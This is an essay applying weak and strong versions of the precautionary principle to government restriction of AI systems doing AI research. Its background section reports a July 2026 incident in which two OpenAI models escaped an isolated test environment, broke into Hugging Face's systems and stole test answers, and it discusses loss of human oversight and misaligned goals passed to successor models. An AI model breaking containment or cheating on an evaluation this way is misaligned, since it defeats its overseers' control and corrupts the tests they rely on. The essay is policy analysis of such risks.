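# The precautionary principle and the automation of AI research

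## What precaution means and why automated AI research tests it

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that call for, or at least permit, action against serious threats before anyone has proved them real. Governments began to write such principles into environmental agreements in the 1980s. The countries around the North Sea adopted one in 1987 to guide the control of pollutants, and agreements on chlorofluorocarbons, biodiversity and climate change also came to include them. Much of the motive came from past failures such as asbestos, where regulators waited for scientific proof that it causes lung disease, which often came too late to prevent the damage.

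The precautionary principle is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry," which is easy to agree with but hard to turn into a rule. The mildest version only forbids governments from using scientific doubt as an excuse for delay. The most demanding version requires them to restrict a dangerous activity until the people behind it show that it is safe enough. The choice of version matters most when caution could itself end in disaster, as it could when governments decide whether to restrict the use of AI systems to do AI research. Fast automation might produce systems that people can no longer correct or stop, but a restriction might let a rival state reach decisive AI capabilities first. The question is whether a government in that position can follow any version of the principle without contradiction.

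### The Rio and Wingspread texts

Two short texts serve as the standard examples. The older is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments agreed to at a conference in Rio de Janeiro that June. Principle 15 commits states to a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

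The other text is a joint statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, treaty negotiators and activists wrote at a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters. The convenor published it in full in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). "When an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment," the participants wrote, "precautionary measures should be taken", even if science has not fully established every link between cause and effect. They added that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to carry out the activity, not on the public. They also wanted an open and democratic process that involves the people affected and considers all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

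Both texts have the same three-part structure. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, took it from the philosopher Neil Manson, who found a harm condition (he called it a damage condition), a knowledge condition and a remedy in every formulation of the principle.

| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition: how bad the threat must be | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
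| Knowledge condition: how well supported it must be | There is a threat, without full scientific certainty | There is a threat, with some causal links not fully established |
| Remedy: what then follows | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Someone should take precautionary measures |

The two statements differ most in their remedies. At Rio, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread participants went further and said that precautionary measures should be taken, but Turner and Hartzell point out that this passive wording leaves open who has to act and who has to pay.

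Both texts apply without full proof of harm, but neither sets a minimum standard of evidence. Turner and Hartzell show why setting one is difficult. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, the principle applies to every risky activity, but if solid evidence is required, it no longer covers the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

The term "precautionary measures" is also loose. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller, and arranging in advance to repair it. For automated AI research, a state could forbid companies to hand the work to AI systems. It could require tests and human approval at set points, or require the systems to run without access to outside networks so that a failure does less damage. It could also plan for repairs, but that looks weak against a loss of control, since the people who would do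 the repairing might no longer be in charge.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Steel treats the three parts as adjustable. For him, a "version" of the principle is any statement that a particular harm condition and knowledge condition together justify a particular precaution. One version is "If irreversible harm is possible, ban the activity." Another is "If there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, switch to an alternative where that is feasible." On this view, the question of whether "the" precautionary principle supports a restriction on AI research is incomplete unless it specifies a version.

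Principle 15 covers only the environment, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. The Wingspread text applies more directly, because it covers human health and calls for a precautionary approach in all human endeavours.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish "risk" from "uncertainty", near-synonyms in ordinary speech, by how much the person choosing knows. Stefánsson gives two gambling examples in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Betting on number 5 at European roulette is a decision under risk, because the bettor knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, including the 1 in 37 chance of winning. Someone who bets on a soccer match is deciding under uncertainty. They can list the outcomes (home win, away win, draw) but have no reliable probability for each, since the result may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets sent off.

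There are worse positions than the soccer bettor's. A government thinking of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space probably cannot list everything that might happen. Stefánsson calls this unawareness, and adds that new technologies and radical policies often leave people in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* has the more common word, ignorance. (Labels vary: some textbooks use "ignorance" for a choice in which the outcomes are clear and nothing at all is known about their probabilities.)

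The distinction matters because the standard method of rational choice needs probabilities. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. A patient can use it when a million similar people have had the same operation and 99 percent of the operations succeeded. Handing AI research over to AI has no such record of past cases. The main outcomes can at least be listed: progress speeds up without mishap, people lose control of the systems, a rival overtakes, or the effort achieves little. So the decision is mostly one under uncertainty, with some ignorance about other outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who face such choices usually have some sense of what is more and less likely, but one too vague to put a meaningful number on.

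### Principles for action, evidence and procedure

Precautionary principles also differ in purpose. Some are used to choose actions, such as the philosopher David Resnik's principle of taking reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats.

Other versions of the precautionary principle set standards of evidence. A virus scanner can err by flagging a harmless program or missing a malicious one, and whoever sets its sensitivity has to decide which error is worse. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false alarms, which would add false claims to the body of knowledge, but a regulator may reasonably prefer a false alarm to missing a poison. Toxicologists apply that preference when they take a dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for people.

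A third group governs procedure, meaning who must show what to whom and which arguments count. It includes the Wingspread clause on the burden of proof and, on one reading, all of Principle 15, because that principle rules out an argument ("we aren't certain yet") without selecting a policy.

In AI research, a precautionary principle can do one of the three jobs without doing the others. A regulator with ambiguous test results from a company's internal model could follow an evidential principle and treat the model as dangerous for now, but still not know whether to stop the work. A procedural principle could require the company to hand over its evidence before it delegates more research to AI, but leave the regulator's decision open. Only a principle that picks actions settles whether to restrict the work, so a contradiction would be most obvious in that kind. The evidential kind has a milder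 form of the same problem. A regulator who gives extra weight to warnings still has to decide which ones, because "this technology may escape control" and "our rival may be racing ahead" are both warnings.

### How AI systems could do AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and improve later AI systems. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

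Automation of AI research has gone furthest in engineering. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

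There is less evidence about research. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. All of these figures are Anthropic's, about its own product, and come from tasks with a clear score. Anthropic says its models are still much worse than people at choosing which problems deserve attention.

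If AI systems came to do that part too, they could design their successors without human help, a process AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic does not treat this as inevitable.

Automating AI research could speed it up because most of the work is incremental. Breakthrough ideas come years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI systems can do that kind of work with almost no human time. Better systems are then better researchers, so the gains could compound. But experiments need computing power no matter how easily ideas come, and a process with many steps moves no faster than its slowest steps allow. When code became plentiful at Anthropic, human review of the code became the bottleneck. No one knows how far these limits will offset the gains, and the evidence that partial automation has already sped up AI progress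 is disputed.

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy research group, described two ways in which speed, though not a harm in itself, could lead to one.

One risk of automating AI research is that dangers arrive sooner, while vaccines, software repairs and new laws take about as long as before. A smaller version of this has already happened in computer security. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in a few weeks, so the hard part of defence became repairing flaws fast enough. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps in capability of that size arrive every week or every day.

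The other is a loss of oversight. When AI systems produce more than people can read, reviewers must either hold the work back or check less of it. A model whose goals differ slightly from what its makers intended could then pass that fault on to the models it builds. Anthropic concedes that such faults might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control.

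An incident in July 2026 made the worry more concrete. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The incident shows that a leading developer failed to contain systems it was studying under controlled conditions, but it is little evidence of how fast automation would go, because the models were not designing successors. IFP considers the dangers hard to assess on existing evidence, but plausible if automation does speed up progress.

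### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures; the number later passed 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

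The signatories' argument has the form of a precautionary one. The harm is that AI capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories call this a real risk and admit that the amount of acceleration is hard to predict. As a modest remedy, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and Zvi observes that this let people sign even though they disagree about how large the danger is.

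The letter is weak evidence about the danger itself. IFP remarks that it contains no specific justification for its claims, and a little under half of the early signatures came from one company, Anthropic. The letter is mainly of interest for the obstacle it describes, the pressure on every company and every country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everybody hold back. Nolan reports the version that most influences governments, a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage.

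### A state with three options

The choice is easiest to study in a simplified case, where a state's companies are ahead in AI and the state has one serious rival. Its government can let automated AI research continue at full speed, restrict it alone whatever the rival does, or slow down within its lead. Under the third option, the government holds its companies back while the rival is still behind, uses the time for safety work, and lets them resume if the rival closes in.

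The government does not know whether fast automation is hazardous or whether the rival will race. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks China is unlikely to join a pause, but that is one analyst's judgment, and the rival's leaders may not have decided yet.

Suppose fast automation is hazardous. If the state proceeds at full speed, it exposes itself to the danger almost regardless of what its rival does. If it restricts research unilaterally and the rival also holds back, the world gains time. If the rival races instead, the same dangerous research continues in another country, perhaps somewhat later, where the state has no say over how carefully it is done.

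Now suppose fast automation is safe. Full speed brings faster growth and perhaps earlier cures. A restriction delays those benefits if the rival also holds back. If the rival races, the restriction may deprive the state of its security without preventing any accident.

Slowing down within the lead is attractive because it seems to avoid the worst of both. Whether it does so depends on how long the lead is and whether the government would notice a rival catching up. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also depends on whether people use the time to improve the safeguards, because otherwise the delay only postpones the hazard.

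In the usual environmental case, the threat is irreversible damage and the precaution costs money. With automated AI research, a government can describe a grave and possibly permanent harm from continuing the research and another from restricting it, but can prove neither. Both would meet the Rio Declaration's harm condition if that condition were not limited to the environment.

The case doesn't list an agreement between the two states as an option because no state can choose one by itself. An agreement appears only as the possibility that the rival holds back. The case also treats the rival's conduct as unknown but unaffected by the first state's choice. But a rival government watches what the other state does, and might respond to a restriction by holding back as well or by speeding up.

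## The weak version and whether it says anything

The weak version of the precautionary principle holds that lack of full certainty is not a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. It rules out one argument for delay but does not require any measure. Suppose a ministry is considering a rule that AI companies must report how much of their research they hand over to AI systems. An official would violate the weak version by arguing that the rule can wait because nobody has proved the practice dangerous, but not by arguing that the rule would cost too much or that companies would evade it. Even after rejecting the first argument, the ministry would still need a good reason to adopt the rule.

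Because of the word "full", the weak version excludes only the demand for complete proof. An official may still argue that the evidence is too thin to justify a costly step. If uncertainty could never count against acting, a government would have to treat a rumour like a well-tested finding.

### The charge that it is a truism

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), describes a continuum of precautionary principles, from "weak versions to which no reasonable person could object" to strong ones that would change regulation fundamentally. He considers the weak ones sensible but calls them a truism. People buy smoke detectors and wear seat belts without proof that they will have a fire or a crash, and governments spend heavily to prevent terrorist attacks that may never come. If everyone already follows a principle, it can't help anyone decide.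 Steel treats this as half of what he calls the dilemma objection, that weak versions are trivial and strong ones incoherent.

"No reasonable person" goes a little too far, since John Harris and Søren Holm argued in 2002, in a debate about bioethics, that even weak forms of the principle are invalid. More importantly, a truism is worth stating if people ignore it, and Sunstein accepts that they do. In a poll published in 1998, nearly one in five Americans agreed that nobody should take steps with economic costs until we are sure global warming is really a problem. Sunstein adds that well-organized private groups like to exploit that wish for certainty.

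The lead industry's association also made the excluded argument in court, in a 1980 case challenging the US Environmental Protection Agency's air-quality standards for lead. The judges saw no reason to make the agency show a medical consensus that the effects were "clearly harmful to health". Sunstein also cites a collection of case studies in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers. Besides asbestos, these include sulphur dioxide, the synthetic hormone DES and the petrol additive MTBE.

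Steel argues more broadly from such cases that policymakers need a corrective to delay. His reason, according to the philosopher Thomas Boyer (2019) in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, is that environmental policy has seen many long and costly delays but relatively few rushes into unnecessary and seriously harmful regulation.

A handful of cases is enough to answer the charge of triviality. If people have really used missing proof as an excuse for delay, a rule against doing so is useful. Steel's conclusion needs more evidence because it depends on how often each mistake happens, and case studies chosen because governments were slow can't show that. Steel does look for cases of excessive precaution and finds them rare or not very harmful. But Boyer points out that this record covers catastrophic threats to health and the environment, while Steel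 applies his principle much more widely, even to pre-emptive war. The record doesn't cover AI research either. The history is a good reason to distrust missing proof as an argument for delay in AI policy, but it doesn't show that delay is the more likely mistake there.

### Steel's rule about rules

Steel also answers the charge by reading the weak version as a restriction on the methods governments use to make decisions. He calls it the Meta-Precautionary Principle. Under it, a government should avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. The principle doesn't select a policy. For example, it doesn't determine whether a government should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water, though it limits how the government may decide.

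This mainly excludes using cost-benefit analysis as the only test. As Steel describes that test, a precaution is warranted only if someone can show that its expected benefits outweigh its expected costs. Expected benefits depend on probabilities, so when nobody has reliable ones, nobody can show that the precaution passes, and the government waits. People still disagree about whether to rely on this test. In February 1981 President Reagan ordered US agencies to put all new federal regulations through cost-benefit analysis before approval. Anyone who would make that analysis the only test has to reject Steel's principle, which suggests that the principle has content.

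A defender of cost-benefit analysis could reply that the method need not stall, because analysts who lack measured frequencies can use their best guesses. That seems right, and it means that Steel's principle excludes only the kind of cost-benefit analysis that waits for firm numbers. But officials can also stall in less obvious ways. The Rio text covers only "cost-effective" measures, so a government could keep asking for one more study of which measure is cheapest. Steel rules this out too, because comparisons of cost should not turn uncertainty into grounds for continual delay.

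Decision rules that pass Steel's filter can still lead to opposite decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and officials can either add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die either way. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the treatment's side effects on animals at −5.

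Maximin and minimax regret are decision rules that need no probabilities. Under maximin, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of treatment is a dead lake plus side effects, or −17, and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Under minimax regret, officials compare each option with the best choice in the same circumstances and pick the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. If they treat the lake when it doesn't need it, they lose 5. If they do nothing when treatment would have worked, they get −12 instead of −5, a loss of 7. Minimax regret therefore favours treatment. Steel's principle allows both rules and doesn't determine which to use.

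Neil Manson, who reviewed Steel's book, has a different complaint. Steel wants precaution in the science, the choice of decision rule and the decision itself, which Manson says counts the same harm two or three times. For instance, scientists who lean towards caution might write a worrying report on genetically modified crops, and officials might then judge the report by a cautious rule. The same could happen if safety testers and regulators both leaned towards treating an AI model as dangerous. Manson's complaint doesn't apply to the weak version on its own, though, because ruling out one bad argument adds no weight to any harm.

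### Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

Researchers disagree about whether automation has begun to accelerate AI progress, and the weak version is meant for this kind of disagreement. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests it has. IFP reports that the company's Mythos models appear to have set a new, higher trendline for growth in capabilities. Over eight months, Anthropic's models also became much better at open-ended tasks from its staff's work that require coming up with several approaches and choosing among them.

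Outside measurements gave less support. Epoch AI, an independent research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and as of August 2026 its benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* then reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. One model above the trend is weak evidence of a new one, and extra computing power could also explain the higher score.

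Both sides can cite Google's findings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has two main findings. The first is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the second is that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

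The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

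These statements may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu was using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for AI systems that help researchers build the next ones, while the report covered the whole process from start to finish. AI could also help a lot without changing the overall pace, if progress would otherwise have slowed, so a steady line on Epoch AI's index doesn't rule out a contribution from automation. The safety report is probably the better evidence, though, because Kavukcuoglu is an executive who was talking about his company's new products.

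The future is even harder to judge. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, used a simple model based on recent trends to forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated 2028 for full automation. Such forecasts are based partly on the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubles roughly every seven months.

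A test of original research gave less dramatic results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human-made technique's improvement, even though the agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These results are early and involve only one technique, but the experiment tests whether an AI system can carry a research project from idea to result, which coding tasks do not.

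Even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate. IFP mentions that useful data could run short, or that skill at problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messy ones. In late November, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in its *Technical primer*, which calls the extent and speed of future automation uncertain and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

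### What a government may not conclude

Under the weak version, a government can't use this dispute as a reason to wait until the experts agree, provided that the possible harm is serious or irreversible, as a loss of control would be. The disagreement doesn't oblige the government to restrict automated AI research under this version either.

Epoch AI's findings up to August and the 15 percent result both count against the idea that fast automation has already arrived, and an official may still cite them to argue that a drastic measure is premature. Sunstein thinks the main task for supporters of the weak version is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. On that scale, the present evidence about AI comfortably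 supports research and disclosure, but it is much less clear whether it supports controls.

Waiting for the dispute to end also poses a practical problem. IFP says that an acceleration could come quickly and with little warning, and companies hold much of the relevant information. A public index can't include a model that a company uses internally and has never released for testing. So a government that waits for a clear public signal may get it only after the acceleration is under way.

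### The Institute for Progress's five criteria

IFP's proposals for near-term policy are a good example of what the weak version can support. Any measure, it suggests, should meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
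4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not set up a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion is the most useful under uncertainty because an official can apply it without estimating how likely the danger is, by asking whether the measure would still be worth having if the danger turned out to be small. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea from Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, who favoured "dual purpose" policies. For instance, some measures against climate change also improve the local environment, whether or not they achieve their main aim.

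IFP derives 23 recommendations from its criteria. One is a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, including those involving models they use only internally. Existing laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose the July breakout. Another is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for AI expertise and testing. IFP also wants the centre to write guidelines with risk thresholds. If a company's automated research crossed a threshold, the government would consider ways to shift computing power and staff towards safety research, defences and practical uses of AI. IFP does not think the current level of automation justifies carrying out such a plan.

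A restriction on automated AI research would have trouble meeting these criteria today. It would delay the benefits of fast automation if that turned out to be safe, which counts against it under the third criterion. A country that imposed it alone could also end up worse off for its caution, which the fourth criterion is meant to prevent. The criteria therefore favour preparing for a restriction over imposing one.

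Few people object to measures that are cheap and useful whatever happens, so the charge of triviality still partly applies. And if the acceleration came faster than expected, a government that had taken only cheap measures might find them inadequate.

### Does international law require more?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, regardless of the results of cost-benefit analysis. In their view, precaution is a general principle of international law, so states may not put off preventive measures because the science is unsettled. They combine this with the right to life in international human rights law, which they read as obliging states to take active steps against threats to life as well as to refrain from killing. They accept that scientists have no consensus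 on how likely AI is to cause extinction, and rely on a general agreement that the risk is above zero.

This argument relies mostly on the right to life. The weak version requires no particular measure, so it can't create a duty to regulate by itself. But under it, a state accused of failing to protect life from AI could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody had proved the danger.

Even that depends on whether the principle binds states, which lawyers dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal contours "remain debated". Sunstein notes that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents and that the European Union's treaty makes it a basis of environmental policy, which supports the view that it is binding. But he also suspects a snowball effect, in which negotiators include the principle because earlier negotiators did. If so, the number of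 documents is weaker evidence of what states believe the law requires.

Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale wrote in 1997 that the principle may have become customary international law, which binds states because they follow it in the belief that they must, though they described opinion as divided. In 2002 a US official, John Graham, said that his government supported precautionary approaches but recognized no universal precautionary principle, which he compared to a unicorn. States are also inconsistent in practice. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

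The argument by Druzin and colleagues also depends on courts applying a principle found mainly in environmental agreements to AI. It is a serious legal argument, but a long way from settled law. If courts did accept it, a state would still have to choose how to regulate, and reporting rules might satisfy a duty to regulate just as a restriction would.

### Uncertainty about the rival

Outside environmental policy, the weak version covers danger from a rival state as well as from the technology, and the government can't be sure how close the rival is. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to collect much more information on Chinese AI companies, partly to be warned when their work poses an imminent risk.

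An adviser who wants to race a rival can argue that uncertainty about the rival is no reason to postpone measures against it, and that the government should speed up its own research now. A colleague who fears a loss of control can use the weak version equally well to argue for slowing down. Leaders can argue for war in the same way, by saying that they can't wait for proof of an enemy's weapons. Steel uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate his consistency test, which the weak version doesn't include and which requires that a version of the principle not recommend against the same precaution it recommends.

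The weak version doesn't contradict itself here, because it requires neither racing nor restraint. It only bars each adviser from dismissing the other's fear as unproven. The condition that measures be cost-effective doesn't settle the choice either, since whether racing or restraint is cost-effective depends partly on how likely each disaster is, and nobody has reliable figures for that.

Some measures make sense to both advisers. Better intelligence would show whether the rival is racing, and stronger protection against theft would make it harder for the rival to copy the most advanced models. But the government still has to decide how fast its own companies may go, which requires a principle that ranks the two dangers or puts the burden of proof on one of the advisers.

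## The strong version and the burden of proof

Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, an official who wants to slow automated AI research would only have to point to a serious threat. The restriction would then stand until the companies showed that the research was safe enough.

The strong version of the precautionary principle combines two claims, which Sachs (2011) states separately in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. The first is that governments should presume in favour of regulating an activity that seriously threatens health or the environment, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat. The second is that whoever wants to carry on with the activity has the burden of overcoming that presumption.

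Either claim can stand without the other. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) defines the strong version by the first claim alone: if we can't rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. Sachs accepts that sometimes only the first claim can apply, because a natural disaster or an epidemic has no proponent to bear the burden of proof. The second claim can also apply without an immediate restriction. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, companies can keep selling a substance of "very high concern" until a set date, after which they may sell it only if they have made a case for it.

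The strong version of the precautionary principle combines a restriction now with a way out for companies that can show safety. A state that capped automated AI research and offered no way to lift the cap would be applying only the restriction. If it let the research continue but gave companies a year to prove it safe, it would be applying only the burden of proof. AI research does have proponents who could carry this burden, but a government can impose it only on those within its jurisdiction, so a regulator in Washington couldn't require a laboratory in Beijing to prove its research safe.

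### The World Charter for Nature

The strong version reached international politics before the weak one did. Sunstein traces its first international recognition to the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which came ten years before the Rio Declaration. Paragraph 11 of the Charter sorts activities by how much they threaten nature:

- People must avoid activities that are likely to cause irreversible damage.
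- Activities that are likely to pose a significant risk require an exhaustive examination first. Their proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and if the potential adverse effects "are not fully understood", the activities "should not proceed".
- Activities that may merely disturb nature require an assessment of their consequences and a plan to minimize the harm.

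The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* draws no such distinctions. It also doesn't specify what the proponent has to prove, and a "precautionary measure" could be as mild as a warning label. It therefore covers more activities than the Charter but requires less of the risky ones. Sachs builds on Wingspread but adds the word "serious", because precautions can be expensive and governments shouldn't impose them for trivial dangers.

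A company could meet the Charter's first condition for risky activities by pointing to large benefits, but hardly any technology could have met the second when it was new. If a government applied the Charter to AI by analogy, a company might argue that the medical and economic gains from automated research outweigh the potential damage. But it could not honestly claim to understand the potential adverse effects fully, so under the second condition the research should stop.

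### What the proponent has to prove

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be, and Sunstein says that everything depends on that standard.

The strictest standards of proof come close to requiring certainty. A 1994 conference on Europe's seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity. The legal scholar Richard Stewart describes a slightly milder version that prohibits potentially harmful activities unless their supporters show "no appreciable risk". Sachs would let legislators choose the standard for each field, such as proof that there is no substantial risk, that the benefits exceed the harms, or that the company follows prescribed safety rules.

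The verdict on automated AI research changes with the standard. On the evidence available in late 2026, the results might look like this:

| What the company must show | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Some evidence that the research is safe | Continue, since companies can already produce some favourable test results |
| It is more likely safe than not | Probably continue, though the regulator would be relying on judgment more than data |
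| Its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage | Unclear, because nobody has a reliable probability for the worst outcomes |
| It poses no appreciable risk | Stop, at least until safety science improves |
| There is no doubt about its safety | Stop, probably for good |

After two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, a developer would find it hard to argue that the risk is not appreciable, but could still produce some evidence of safety.

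Let *H* be the loss if the regulator permits research that turns out to be hazardous, and *B* the loss if it blocks research that would have been safe. If the regulator assigns probability *p* to the research being safe, the expected loss from permitting it is (1 − *p*) × *H*, and the expected loss from blocking it is *p* × *B*. The two are equal when *p* = *H* / (*H* + *B*), so this is the standard of proof that minimizes expected loss. If *H* is 99 times as large as *B*, the company has to bring the regulator to 99 percent confidence.

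Suppose that blocking safe research would also let a rival state pull ahead, and that the regulator considers this half as bad as a loss of control. Then *B* is half of *H*, and the required confidence falls to about 67 percent. No regulator could apply the formula directly, because nobody has a reliable figure for *p*. But a very high standard of proof makes sense only if a needless restriction does comparatively little harm, which may not hold when a rival state could pull ahead.

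Critics of the strong version often assume the strictest standard of proof. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) uses examples such as nuclear power and genetically modified food to suggest that the strong version imposes a burden "that cannot be met". He also makes a separate objection, that strong precaution forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Sachs replies that proponents of an activity have to show acceptable risk, not zero risk, and that Sunstein uses an extreme definition in which even speculative evidence of a possible risk triggers regulation. The second point is slightly unfair to Sunstein, whose definition does require some scientific plausibility. But Sachs is right that moving the burden of proof to the proponent doesn't mean requiring certainty.

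### Sachs's case for moving the burden

Sachs's main argument is about information, and his example is the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 as it stood when he wrote in 2011, before Congress revised it in 2016. The Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and it took two to ten years to finalize each rule ordering companies to run tests. In 35 years, it required tests for about 200 of the 84,000 chemicals that had come onto the market, and it restricted five. A manufacturer that studied its own product risked producing evidence against itself. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the result "strategic ignorance".

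A manufacturer that must prove its product is safe before selling it has a financial incentive to find out whether it is. Under REACH, companies must submit basic toxicity data for any chemical they make or import in quantities of ten tons or more. Sachs cites estimates that this testing would cost between €3 billion and €13 billion over eleven years, in a global industry with annual revenues of nearly $1 trillion.

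American drug law similarly bars a company from selling a new drug until it has shown the regulator that the drug is safe and effective. Critics of strong precaution have argued that it would have kept antibiotics off the market. Sachs answers that companies have kept developing antibiotics under these rules, in what he calls the world's most innovative drug industry. That is good evidence that putting the burden of proof on the proponent doesn't have to end innovation, though it doesn't show how many useful drugs arrived late or never arrived.

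Sachs also proposes "precautionary triggers" that would limit the burden of proof to the most worrying cases. The European Commission, for example, expected about 1,500 of 30,000 registered chemicals to count as "of very high concern." "Regulatory offramps" would then lift the default for a manufacturer who shows that a hazardous chemical's actual risk is not substantial, that limits on exposure can control it, or that the benefits outweigh it. To keep the chemical on the market, the manufacturer would also have to look for a safer substitute.

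Much of this carries over to AI. AI companies know far more about their internal models than any regulator does, and they have little reason to publish bad news. Sachs recommends strong precaution where lawsuits after the event would be inadequate, such as when the victims never agreed to the risk or the company could not pay for the damage. A loss of control would be a clear example. The trigger might be the share of research that AI systems do without human review, and an offramp might be proof that the systems work in a properly isolated environment.

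He divides the burden of proof into a burden of production, which is the duty to study the risks and hand over the evidence, and a burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the regulator. AI companies could take on the first now. The second is harder because no test for whether an AI system will escape human control is as trusted as toxicologists' established tests for whether a substance causes cancer.

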